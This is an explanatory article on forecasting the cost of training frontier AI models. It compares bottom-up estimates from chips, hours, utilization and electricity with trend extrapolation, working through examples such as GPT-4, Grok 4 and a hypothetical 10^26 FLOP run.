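# Bottom-up estimates and trend extrapolation in forecasting AI training costs

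## What training costs mean and the two ways to forecast them

The training cost of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the money its developer spends to produce it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* puts this cost at around $900 for the original Transformer, a 2017 model whose architecture underlies virtually every large language model today, and about $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023. Regulators, investors and AI forecasters want to know what future models will cost, and there are two basic ways to estimate it. One is to add up the costs of the chips, running time, electricity and staff that a model will need. The other is to extend the trend in past costs.

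### What a training run consumes

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, its parameters, to turn an input into an output. During a training run, computers repeatedly pass data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a run, which was about 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra.

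Arithmetic on that scale takes thousands of specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The developer installs them in servers, connects the servers into a cluster and runs it for months. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models now train for more than 100 days on tens of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that developers split text into.

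The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. A great deal of other computing comes before it, including small-scale experiments, failed attempts, the generation of artificial training data, and models that are never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), of the research institute Epoch AI, observe that people who discuss the cost of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its day) often mean only the final run. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final runs of models it released.

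### Four costs with one name

Chips remain usable after a training run ends. A company that buys a cluster, trains a model on it for three months and then uses it for other work can therefore give several legitimate figures for the model's cost.

Amortized cost counts only the value the hardware loses during the run, which is the difference between what the cluster is worth at the start and at the end. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more per dollar. Studies usually add the cost of electricity. Cloud-rental cost is the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) multiplied by the hourly market price of renting a chip. It is simpler to calculate, but it tends to overstate what large developers pay, since they mostly own their chips or rent them under private agreements. Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the cluster. Development cost covers the final run,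 the experiments, failures and evaluation around it, and the research staff's pay.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has published cost estimates on all four bases, though the development estimate excludes staff. Most of these estimates come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024), the most detailed study of training costs.

| Cost | What it counts | GPT-4 | Source |
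|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized | Hardware value used up in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Cloud-rental | Chip-hours of the final run at market rental prices | $78 million | Stanford HAI |
| Development (hardware only) | Hardware value used up in the final run and the work around it | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Acquisition | Purchase of the whole cluster | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

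Staff costs would add substantially to the $90 million. Hardware made up 47–64% of development cost in the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in depth, which implies a total of very roughly $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4.

At an MIT event, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. He replied that it had cost more than that and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. His answer is consistent with both the implied development cost and the acquisition cost, and it would be consistent with the cloud-rental cost if the $78 million estimate were somewhat too low. Writers often quote it as the true cost of GPT-4, but Altman didn't define which costs he meant, so it can't confirm or refute much.

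In 2023, the researcher Yafah Edelman estimated how much a company has to spend to create a frontier model. This includes buying all the hardware and paying for power, salaries and other running costs during development, for up to about a year. From public information on spending and investment, Edelman estimated that GPT-4 cost $500 million, and a rough calculation of the hardware's price came to the same amount. Renting the chips for the final run alone would have cost only about $60 million, but Edelman thought that number was misleading. Rental prices that low require commitments of several years, which cover most of a chip's useful life, so a lab that signs one is closer to buying the chips with a loan than to renting them for a single run.

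Edelman's half billion is therefore comparable to the $800 million, and the two figures differ because the estimators made different assumptions about similar quantities. Cottier and colleagues produced both the $40 million and the $800 million figures for the same chips. The twentyfold gap arises because the first is an amortized cost and the second is an acquisition cost. They recommend using amortized cost to study the economics of training and running models over a long period, and acquisition cost to assess the capital a newcomer would need and the financial risk it would take.

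### Adding up and extending

To make a bottom-up estimate, a forecaster prices each component and adds up the prices. For a model due in 2028, the forecaster would need the number of chips, the price of each, the length of the run, the power bill and the payroll. To extrapolate a trend, the forecaster instead plots the total cost of past frontier models against their release dates, fits a line and reads off its value for 2028. Cottier and colleagues did this with 41 models, found growth of about 2.4 times a year, and concluded that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

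Psychologists draw a related distinction between the inside view, in which a forecaster reasons from the details of the case at hand, and the outside view, in which the forecaster looks at how similar cases turned out. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Daniel Kahneman illustrates the two with a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision-making. About a year into the work, the members privately wrote down how long they would need to finish a draft, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside-view forecast a fluke, but argues that well-chosen past cases show roughly where the answer lies. *Timid Choices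 and Bold Forecasts*, a paper on risk-taking in organizations, likewise traces overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view, in which people anchor predictions on plans and neglect past statistics.

Bottom-up estimates match the inside view fairly well, but trend extrapolation matches the outside view less well. A list of components is a kind of plan, and anything the planner forgets enters the total at zero. Kahneman's team had also extrapolated, from the pace of its first two chapters, and he counts that among its mistakes. A cost trend is a much better basis because it covers many models from many developers, but it is still one history. To learn how often such trends change or end, a forecaster needs to look at other technologies whose costs once moved just as steadily. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that "outside view" has come to cover too many different practices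 and proposes narrower terms. These include trend extrapolation and reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster predicts a case from the outcomes of similar past cases.

Most real forecasts of training cost combine the two methods. Developers seldom publish what their runs cost, so the points on the cost trend are themselves bottom-up estimates. Cottier and colleagues describe their amortized method as "bottom-up", apply it to each model, and then fit a line to the results. An error that affects every point in the same proportion, such as too high a price per chip-hour, raises the whole line without changing the growth rate. For example, when they switch to cloud-rental prices, costs double on average but the growth rate hardly changes. An error that grows over time does more harm because it changes the growth rate. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped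 disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. As a result, the most recent estimates are becoming the least certain, and they matter a great deal to a forecast.

Bottom-up forecasts also rely on trend extrapolation. Nobody can look up the price of a chip in 2028, so a bottom-up forecaster has to extend a trend in chip prices, and probably trends in the length of training runs and the price of power as well. Much of the difference between the methods is whether they extrapolate the total cost or its parts.

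### Past runs and future runs

Estimating the cost of a past training run differs from forecasting the cost of a future one. A past run has a true cost that somebody at the company could find, but outsiders lack some of the information needed to calculate it. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, Epoch AI had to allow for a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Satellite images of the data center helped Epoch AI estimate the cluster's size, and a leak or a stock-market prospectus could narrow both ranges further.

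Bottom-up estimation is the obvious method for a training run that has already happened, and a trend line offers only a rough check. For a run planned for 2029, neither method is the obvious choice. There is no chip count to find because the developer hasn't settled on a cluster, suppliers haven't set their prices, and investors may decide that the model isn't worth the money. A method's success at estimating past costs is therefore weak evidence that it can forecast future ones.

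Such extrapolations also assume that the past trend continues, a condition people often omit when they repeat the figures. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reports an Epoch AI projection whose middle line reached $140 billion for the most expensive model by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called that line "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" and distinguished it from an all-things-considered forecast.

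### Cheaper and more expensive at once

The cost of a fixed capability, such as matching GPT-4 on a particular set of tests, falls over time. Chips deliver more computation per dollar, better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed, and latecomers can copy what worked. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly available model, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI. (Parameter count is only a rough proxy for cost.)

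The cost of the frontier run has risen, however, because developers have put the savings, and much more money, into larger runs. Meyer reports Sevilla's calculation that the compute in the largest runs grew about fourfold a year while efficiency improved 1.3-fold, so the cost roughly tripled each year. A chart that the writer Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's database shows the cost of the most expensive run growing roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026.

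So headlines about cheap AI and very expensive AI can both be right. Epoch AI recalls that the stock market reacted sharply when the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. The result was good evidence of what it costs to catch up, but much weaker evidence of what the leading companies would spend next.

### Who uses the forecasts, and what mixing definitions does to them

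Lawmakers have written training costs into bills. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill used cloud-rental cost, based on average market prices at the start of training. On the estimates above, GPT-4 cost $78 million by that measure, which is below the threshold, but its acquisition cost was eight times the threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, while the $100 million threshold stayed fixed. A fixed sum buys more computation each year that rental prices fall, so predicting how many models such a law would cover requires a forecast of how fast developers' spending will grow.

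A government that starts from nothing and wants to build its own frontier models has to raise a sum much closer to the cost of a data center than to the amortized cost of a training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a policy paper on national AI capability, cites both figures, a billion-dollar run by 2027 on the amortized trend and nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data center. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) handles this distinction well by giving separate cost brackets for the cluster and the training run in each generation of models.

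Investors mostly use company totals, which are a different measure. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that the company reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in all of 2025, and even that narrower figure covers several models. People who forecast AI progress treat cost as a limit, because if capability depends on ever larger training runs, growth has to slow when nobody can pay for the next one. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, warned in 2023 that the hardware for a single frontier model could in theory cost more than US GDP by around the mid-2030s.

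Mixing definitions of cost distorts extrapolated forecasts the most, because extrapolation compounds the error. Cottier and colleagues estimate the hardware part of development cost at $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4, a rise of about 22-fold. Comparing GPT-3's $4 million with GPT-4's $800 million acquisition cost would instead give a 200-fold rise. If each rise were repeated once, the consistent series would reach about $2 billion for the next model, while the mixed series would reach $160 billion.

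## Estimating one run from chips, hours and electricity

A bottom-up estimate of a final training run needs one division and one multiplication. The division converts the run's training compute into chip-hours, and the multiplication converts chip-hours into dollars:

Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600 seconds per hour)

Cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second on a chip's datasheet, and utilization is the share of that maximum achieved in training. An H100-class chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which California's vetoed bill would have started to apply. At 35% utilization, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run takes 2.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 80 million chip-hours. A cluster of 30,000 chips would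 take 111 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $160 million.

Both the 35% and the $2 are assumptions. When Denain and Wu priced final runs with this formula, they allowed utilization to range from 15% to 35% and the hourly price from $1.50 to $3.00. The same 10^26 FLOP then costs anything from $120 million to $560 million:

| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
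| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $240 million |
| 25% | 112 million | $170 million | $220 million | $340 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $280 million | $370 million | $560 million |

That is nearly a fivefold range for a run whose size the estimator knows exactly. In practice the size is uncertain too.

### Counting the operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to estimate a run's FLOP. The first needs only the model's size and the amount of training data. Passing one token forward through a model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each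 token, so only the active parameters count. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this rough rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

The second way reverses the cost formula's first step, multiplying the number of chips by the duration, the peak speed and the utilization to estimate the training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either method, provided the result is accurate to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are less accurate. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods give similar answers when a developer discloses the necessary details, but differ by up to a factor of two when the estimator has to guess some of them.

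Even that may be too optimistic for the hardest cases, because both methods can rely on the same poor information. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, grades each entry by how far off it could be. A "confident" entry should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is graded "speculative" because its figure depends on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

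When outsiders know more about the cluster than about the model, they can multiply chips by hours instead of deriving chip-hours from FLOP. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5 because it had better evidence on the chips and dates than on the FLOP. The geometric midpoints of its ranges come to about 185 million H100-hours and $390 million.

### How much of the peak a run achieves

Chips run below their peak speed because data takes time to arrive from memory or other chips, and some calculations can't begin until others finish. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual utilization range for language models, and Epoch AI's documentation gives 30–50% for large runs. Denain and Wu chose a lower range because the Chinese developers they studied used H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 50% utilization and $2 an hour, the 10^26 run would cost only $112 million.

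Newer evidence supports the lower range. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites an internal memo that put xAI's utilization at around 11% when the company had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival firm called that appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40%. Utilization is low partly because demand for chips comes in bursts, with quiet periods while researchers study one run's results and decide on the next.

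Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has enough detail to check the formula on a recent model. In pretraining, the first and usually longest phase, Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens with 23.4 billion active parameters, which makes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of six. The company used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days and measured utilization against a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Utilization was 21% when the run was going smoothly, but slow recovery after each restart lowered the average to 18%. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that survived into the final model. Most of the rest went to crashes, 103 recoveries and lost work, but the company also used the cluster for something else for 1.7 days. Multiplying chips, time, peak speed, 18% and 77% gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, within 10% of the rule-of-six estimate.

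So the formula holds, but it is easy to put the wrong utilization into it. A forecaster who used the 21% would have predicted 2.0 million chip-hours for Beam, but the run occupied its cluster for 3.2 million. Over that whole period, the chips averaged about 13% of their peak performance. A company that pays by the hour also pays for the time lost to crashes, and outsiders rarely learn how many crashes there were.

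Number formats can also cause errors. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an H100 has two different peak speeds. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations per second per H100 for DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit training, in a test on 1,024 chips with the work spread evenly among them. That is 37% of the 16-bit peak but only about 19% of the 8-bit peak. Either percentage gives the right cost when used with its own peak, but combining the 37% with the 8-bit peak would wrongly halve the estimate.

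### Pricing chips the developer owns

A developer that owns its cluster pays no hourly price, so the estimator has to construct one. Cottier and colleagues start with the price of a bare chip, multiply it by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 to cover the network that joins the servers into a cluster. The first factor is an average over three Nvidia chips for which they found prices both alone and in a server. The second comes from an estimate that the network accounts for 19% of a cluster's cost. An A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, cost about $15,000 by itself, and the two factors bring that to roughly $30,000 installed. A later version of the formula, on Epoch AI's *Estimation* page for its GPU cluster data, keeps both factors but takes off 15%, since large buyers often negotiate a discount.

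The hardware then loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so after a year a chip retains 10^(−0.14), or about 72%, of its value. Cottier and colleagues took this rate from the historical improvement in GPUs' price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. Two formulas follow:

Start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

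Amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, the continuous annual rate of depreciation. The second formula assumes that value falls in a straight line, which slightly overstates the loss. For a run lasting a full year, it gives a loss of 32% instead of the exact 28%, but for the usual run of a few months the difference is negligible.

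These formulas account for most of the gap between the $800 million acquisition cost of GPT-4's hardware and its $40 million amortized cost. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about two years after A100s reached buyers. If the run lasted three months, the chips were 1.75 years old when it began, and the cluster was worth about $455 million. At an annual depreciation rate of 0.32, the cluster lost 8% of that value over the three months, or $37 million. Electricity accounts for the rest of the $40 million.

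The assumed depreciation rate has a modest effect on the estimated cost. When Cottier and colleagues raised it to 0.18, estimated costs rose by 10% on average, and when they lowered it to 0.10, estimated costs fell by 15%. With faster depreciation, a run uses up a larger share of the chips' value, but the chips are worth less when it starts, so the two effects partly cancel.

Chip prices are a bigger problem, especially for Google's TPUs, which Google has never sold. For these, Cottier and colleagues took the geometric mean of a low estimate, based on manufacturing cost, and a high one, based on the price of a comparable GPU. For the fourth-generation TPU, the estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, which gives a mean of roughly $5,200. This is a reasonable compromise, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

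Electricity is the simplest component:

Energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × average share of rated power drawn × facility overhead × electricity price

Rated power includes the chip's share of the server, and the overhead covers cooling and power distribution. Cottier and colleagues assumed that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average. They set the overhead at 10% for the data centers of the largest cloud companies and 25% for others. On average across their models, the chips made up 44% of amortized cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. In the four models they examined in depth, energy was only 2–6% of development cost. A 50% error in the electricity price therefore changes the total by only a few percent. Large clusters have difficulty obtaining enough power, which energy's share of the cost doesn't measure.

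### Grok 4, priced twice

Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 starts from 246 million H100-hours and uses both ways of pricing them. The first calculation, based on a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, gives a median cost of $490 million.

The second calculation adds the GPUs' depreciation to the cost of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the other hardware around it, by 1.2 for the facility, and by 0.75 because average draw is below the maximum. The result is about 1.28 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, or roughly 310 gigawatt-hours for the run. At $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $40 million. For depreciation, Epoch AI estimates how long the GPUs will hold their value and charges the run for its share of that period. The median total is again $490 million.

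The agreement between the two methods confirms very little, because both multiply the same 246 million chip-hours. If the true number were half as large, both answers would fall to about $245 million and still agree. The comparison tests only the price of a chip-hour, which is about $2 in rent versus about $1.83 in depreciation plus $0.16 in power. Even those prices aren't fully independent, since a cloud company bases its rents partly on what it pays for hardware and power.

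The match also depends on the depreciation rule. Under the older 2024 formula, a chip would lose $1.83 an hour only if it was worth about $50,000 installed when training began, well above the $30,000 that an installed A100 cost new. That formula put amortized costs at about half of cloud-rental costs, and using it would probably have given a noticeably lower figure for Grok 4 under the second method.

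The chip-hour figure is the weak point of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred it from what it knew of Grok 3's training and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and it describes the company's public statements as often vague. Epoch AI also puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Doing that in 246 million H100-hours would take 57% utilization against the 16-bit peak, which is above the range Epoch AI considers typical. xAI may have done much of the training with 8-bit numbers, or one of the two figures may be wrong. Starting from the FLOP figure and assuming 35% utilization would give 400 million chip-hours and a cost of $800 million. This discrepancy is much more informative than the two methods' agreement at $490 million, because it concerns the chip-hours, which both methods use.

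### How errors combine

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, its errors are easiest to handle as logarithms:

ln(cost) = ln(FLOP) − ln(peak speed) − ln(utilization) + ln(price)

If the errors in the inputs are independent, the variances of these logarithms add. The combined error is then smaller than the worst case, because the inputs are unlikely to all be badly wrong in the direction that raises the cost. Cottier and colleagues say the two largest uncertainties for models trained on GPUs are the chip price (a factor of 2) and the chip-hours (a factor of 3). In the worst case, these multiply to a factor of 6. Adding the squares of their logarithms gives 0.48 + 1.21 = 1.69, whose square root is 1.30, so the combined error is a factor of e^1.30, or about 3.7. Their full simulation, which also includes the smaller uncertainties, gives a 90% range from 0.3 to 4 times the central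 estimate.

The same arithmetic gives a better estimate for the 10^26 run than the table does. Denain and Wu treat the ends of their ranges as the 10th and 90th percentiles of log-normal distributions, in which an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor. Combining utilization and price this way gives a median of $260 million and an 80% range of $150 million to $450 million. The opening figure of $160 million is near the bottom of that range because it is based on the highest utilization. On these assumptions, there is an almost 90% chance that the true cost would exceed $160 million.

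The range narrows mainly because the errors are assumed to be independent, and that assumption often fails when an estimator adds up several models. Suppose a company trains ten models of equal cost, and each estimate has the uncertainty just described, a standard deviation of about 45%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the total shrinks to about 14%. If all ten estimates rest on the same wrong rental price or utilization, the errors don't cancel, and the total is as uncertain in percentage terms as each estimate. Denain and Wu regard both inputs as conditions of the market or the period, so in each round of their simulation they draw one utilization and one price and apply them to every model. This is the cautious choice, because drawing separate values for each model would make the total look more precise without any new evidence.

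### What the total leaves out

A simulation of this kind leaves out any cost that is missing from the formula. The largest such cost is usually development work other than the final run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. They had little evidence for this range, and it varied widely. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added 14% to the compute of the main run, while in the BLOOM project, an open effort to build a model of similar size, about 63% of the compute went to smaller models.

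More recent figures suggest a larger multiple. Denain and Wu put final runs at 23% of research compute spending at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12% at another, Z.ai, compared with about a tenth at OpenAI, so total spending was four to ten times the cost of the final runs. These figures aren't fully comparable with the earlier estimate because they cover a whole company's research and count dollars, which buy fewer useful operations in experiments than in a well-run final run. Still, a forecaster who estimates a company's research budget by doubling the cost of the final run will probably get a figure that is far too low.

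Reinforcement learning causes a less obvious error. In this phase a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to how well it did. The phase is part of the final run, and its FLOP may already be in the total, but each operation costs more because the chips achieve much less of their peak speed. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, which keeps the chips waiting on memory, and in the simplest setups every chip waits for the longest answer in the batch. In tests on 32 GPUs, *RollPacker* (2025) found that writing answers took about 70% of each training step. *BubbleSpec* (2026) reports that chips can be idle or underused for more than 60% of the time spent writing answers. Developers can avoid some of this by running the writing and the adjusting independently.

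Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests how poorly outsiders know the figure. Even a small amount of such training can add a lot to the cost. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of the 10^26 operations and ran at 5% utilization, with the rest at 35%, the run would need 128 million chip-hours instead of 80 million. At $2 an hour it would cost $257 million, 44% of it for reinforcement learning.

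The share can also be much larger than a tenth. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam. If the GPUs ran throughout, they used about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. An estimate based on Beam's parameters and pretraining tokens would have missed more than half of the computing.

Developers also train reward models to score answers, and use larger "teacher" models to train smaller ones or to write training data. An article by Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter notes that producing such synthetic data for phi-4, an extreme case, took about 25% as much computation as pretraining. Epoch AI's own FLOP figures exclude these uses. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data that a developer keeps private, including discarded samples, but lets developers leave out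 reward models, teachers and failed experiments. Those rules may suit a regulator gauging what a model can do, but developers still pay for the excluded computation, so an official compute figure may be too low for estimating cost.

The amortized method also omits the data center building, its operating staff, the purchase of training data and interest on the money that bought the hardware. Rental prices cover most of these indirectly, because a cloud company has to recover the cost of its buildings and loans, but they don't cover data. Interest alone could add half to the $40 million amortized estimate for GPT-4, since borrowing $800 million for its cluster at an illustrative rate of 10% a year would cost $20 million over a three-month run.

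## Fitting the cost trend and extending it

To fit a cost trend, a forecaster plots past models' costs on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. Costs that grow by a constant factor each year then fall along a straight line:

log10(cost) = a + b × years

Log-linear regression finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The slope, b, is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, so costs multiply by 10^b each year. For the 41 frontier models that Cottier and colleagues fitted, b is 0.38, which means costs multiplied by 2.4 each year and doubled about every nine months. The 90% interval for the yearly factor is 2.0 to 2.9.

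The fit has an R-squared of 0.58, so the line accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithms of the costs. Individual costs scatter widely around it. In Epoch AI's table of training costs, GPT-2 cost about $4,000 in February 2019, while OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost about $4 million that December.

### From GPT-4 to a billion dollars

To forecast the most expensive model at the start of 2027, Cottier and colleagues began with GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and applied the growth rate for 3.8 years:

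$40 million × 2.4^3.8 = $40 million × 28 = $1.1 billion

At 2.0 times a year the answer is $560 million, and at 2.9 it is $2.3 billion.

The forecast depends on the starting point as much as on the slope. Gemini Ultra cost $30 million in December 2023, and the same growth rate from there gives only $440 million by January 2027. A line fitted to the 51 models in Epoch AI's table that came out before 2024 has the same slope of 2.4, but it puts a typical frontier model at about $2 million in March 2023, a twentieth of GPT-4's cost, and at about $60 million in January 2027. The billion-dollar figure is therefore a forecast for the most expensive model, and it assumes that this model will cost about 20 times as much as a typical frontier model, as GPT-4 did.

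### Why the true range is wider

The range from $560 million to $2.3 billion covers only uncertainty about the slope. Even a forecaster who knew the slope exactly couldn't say how far the next model would be from the line. A prediction interval includes both uncertainties:

Forecast error² = scatter² × (1 + 1/n) + (standard error of the slope × years from the middle of the data)²

Here n is the number of models. Their release dates span about seven years, so an R-squared of 0.58 implies scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.65 orders of magnitude. The slope's standard error is about 0.05, and January 2027 is some six years from the middle of the data. The two terms come to 0.43 and 0.09, and the square root of their sum gives a forecast error of 0.72 orders of magnitude. A 90% interval extends about 1.7 times that far in each direction, a factor of roughly 17, compared with a factor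 of two from the uncertainty in the slope alone.

That factor applies to a frontier model picked at random. The cost of the most expensive model of a period should vary less, because it is the largest of several, so the right range for the billion-dollar forecast is somewhere between the two. Errors in the cost estimates also cause part of the scatter. If those errors are independent and as large as Cottier and colleagues think, they make up about a third of the variance, and the rest is real differences in what developers spent. The formula also assumes a fixed growth rate. If the rate drifts, forecast errors grow faster with the forecast horizon.

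### Choices that move the slope

Switching to cloud-rental prices barely changes the slope, but leaving out the models trained on Google's TPUs raises growth to 3.0 times a year. Gemini Ultra used more than twice GPT-4's compute, yet its estimated cost is lower because Cottier and colleagues priced Google's chips partly at manufacturing cost. Low estimates for recent models like this one probably flatten the trend. The fit without TPUs is tighter, with an R-squared of 0.77, but it omits one of the largest developers.

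In an earlier report for Epoch AI, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Cottier fitted a trend to the costs of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Few developers had disclosed their chips and running times, so Cottier estimated most of the costs by dividing each system's compute by the amount of computation a dollar bought on the average GPU of the time. Costs across all the systems grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1-fold. For 25 "large-scale" systems, those with unusually high compute for their date, costs grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold.

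A few early outliers explain much of that slow growth, because a very high point near the start of a series flattens the fitted line. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, cost an estimated $1.5 million, and no system exceeded that for about four years. Cottier noted that the gap between the two growth rates couldn't last, since ordinary systems would soon overtake the large ones in cost, but still concluded that spending on the largest runs was growing more slowly.

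The most recent and highest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, which reports training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, without an interval or sample size. The dashboard's other figures imply a similar rate. Compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which together would make costs grow about 3.4-fold a year.

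| Costs in the fit | Models | Growth per year (90% interval) | Growth from March 2023 to January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized | 41 | 2.4 (2.0–2.9) | 28-fold |
| Amortized, without TPUs | 22 | 3.0 (2.4–3.7) | 65-fold |
| Cloud-rental | 36 | 2.5 (2.1–3.1) | 33-fold |
| Acquisition | 40 | 2.5 (2.1–3.0) | 33-fold |
| 2023 report, all systems | 124 | 3.1 (2.3–3.6) | 73-fold |
| 2023 report, large-scale systems | 25 | 1.6 (1.3–2.5) | 6-fold |
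| 2026 dashboard | Not stated | 3.5 | 117-fold |

Epoch AI's cost table still gives the older estimate of 2.4-fold growth per year as its headline figure. A line fitted to all 59 entries, including the eight from 2024 and 2025, gives growth of about 2.7-fold per year. Costs have probably grown faster than 2.4-fold per year recently, but eight models are weak evidence for any particular rate.

### Which models are on the chart

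Cottier and colleagues included a model if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They preferred this rule to one such as "the top few percent" because it depends only on whether the database contains the largest models, not on how many small ones it contains. Taking the top 3, 5 or 20 gave similar growth rates. Selecting models by their distance above the compute trend gave a flatter cost trend because it excluded many of the cheap early models.

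No selection rule can include a model whose costs outsiders can't estimate. Epoch AI's table has one entry for 2025, Grok 4 at $500 million, and none for 2026. It has no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Claude models. If the companies that stopped publishing details are the biggest spenders, the trend line is too low for recent years. It could also be too high, because the models whose costs outsiders can still estimate may be those trained on conspicuously large clusters, such as xAI's.

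Filling the gaps with guesses introduces another bias. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI may infer a model's training compute from benchmark scores when it can count neither the hardware nor the operations. This method would overestimate the compute used by a developer that gets more capability from each operation.

Random errors affect the estimated growth rate much less. In the 2023 report, Cottier repeatedly refitted the line after multiplying each system's compute by a random factor between one half and two, and the growth rates hardly changed.

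### The case for extending the line

Nobody has a complete list of the reasons training costs have risen. Investors became more willing to pay, competitors tried to outdo each other, and engineers learned to connect more chips in one cluster. A forecaster who extends the trend in total cost doesn't have to identify these causes or work out how they interact. If their combined effect continues roughly as before, the forecast will be about right. A bottom-up forecaster has to predict the size of the cluster and the length of the run separately, and may miss what drives them.

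The advantage is limited here because the points on the chart are themselves bottom-up estimates. The line reflects an unlisted cause that leads developers to use more chips for longer, but not a cost that the estimator's formula omits, such as interest on the money used to buy the cluster.

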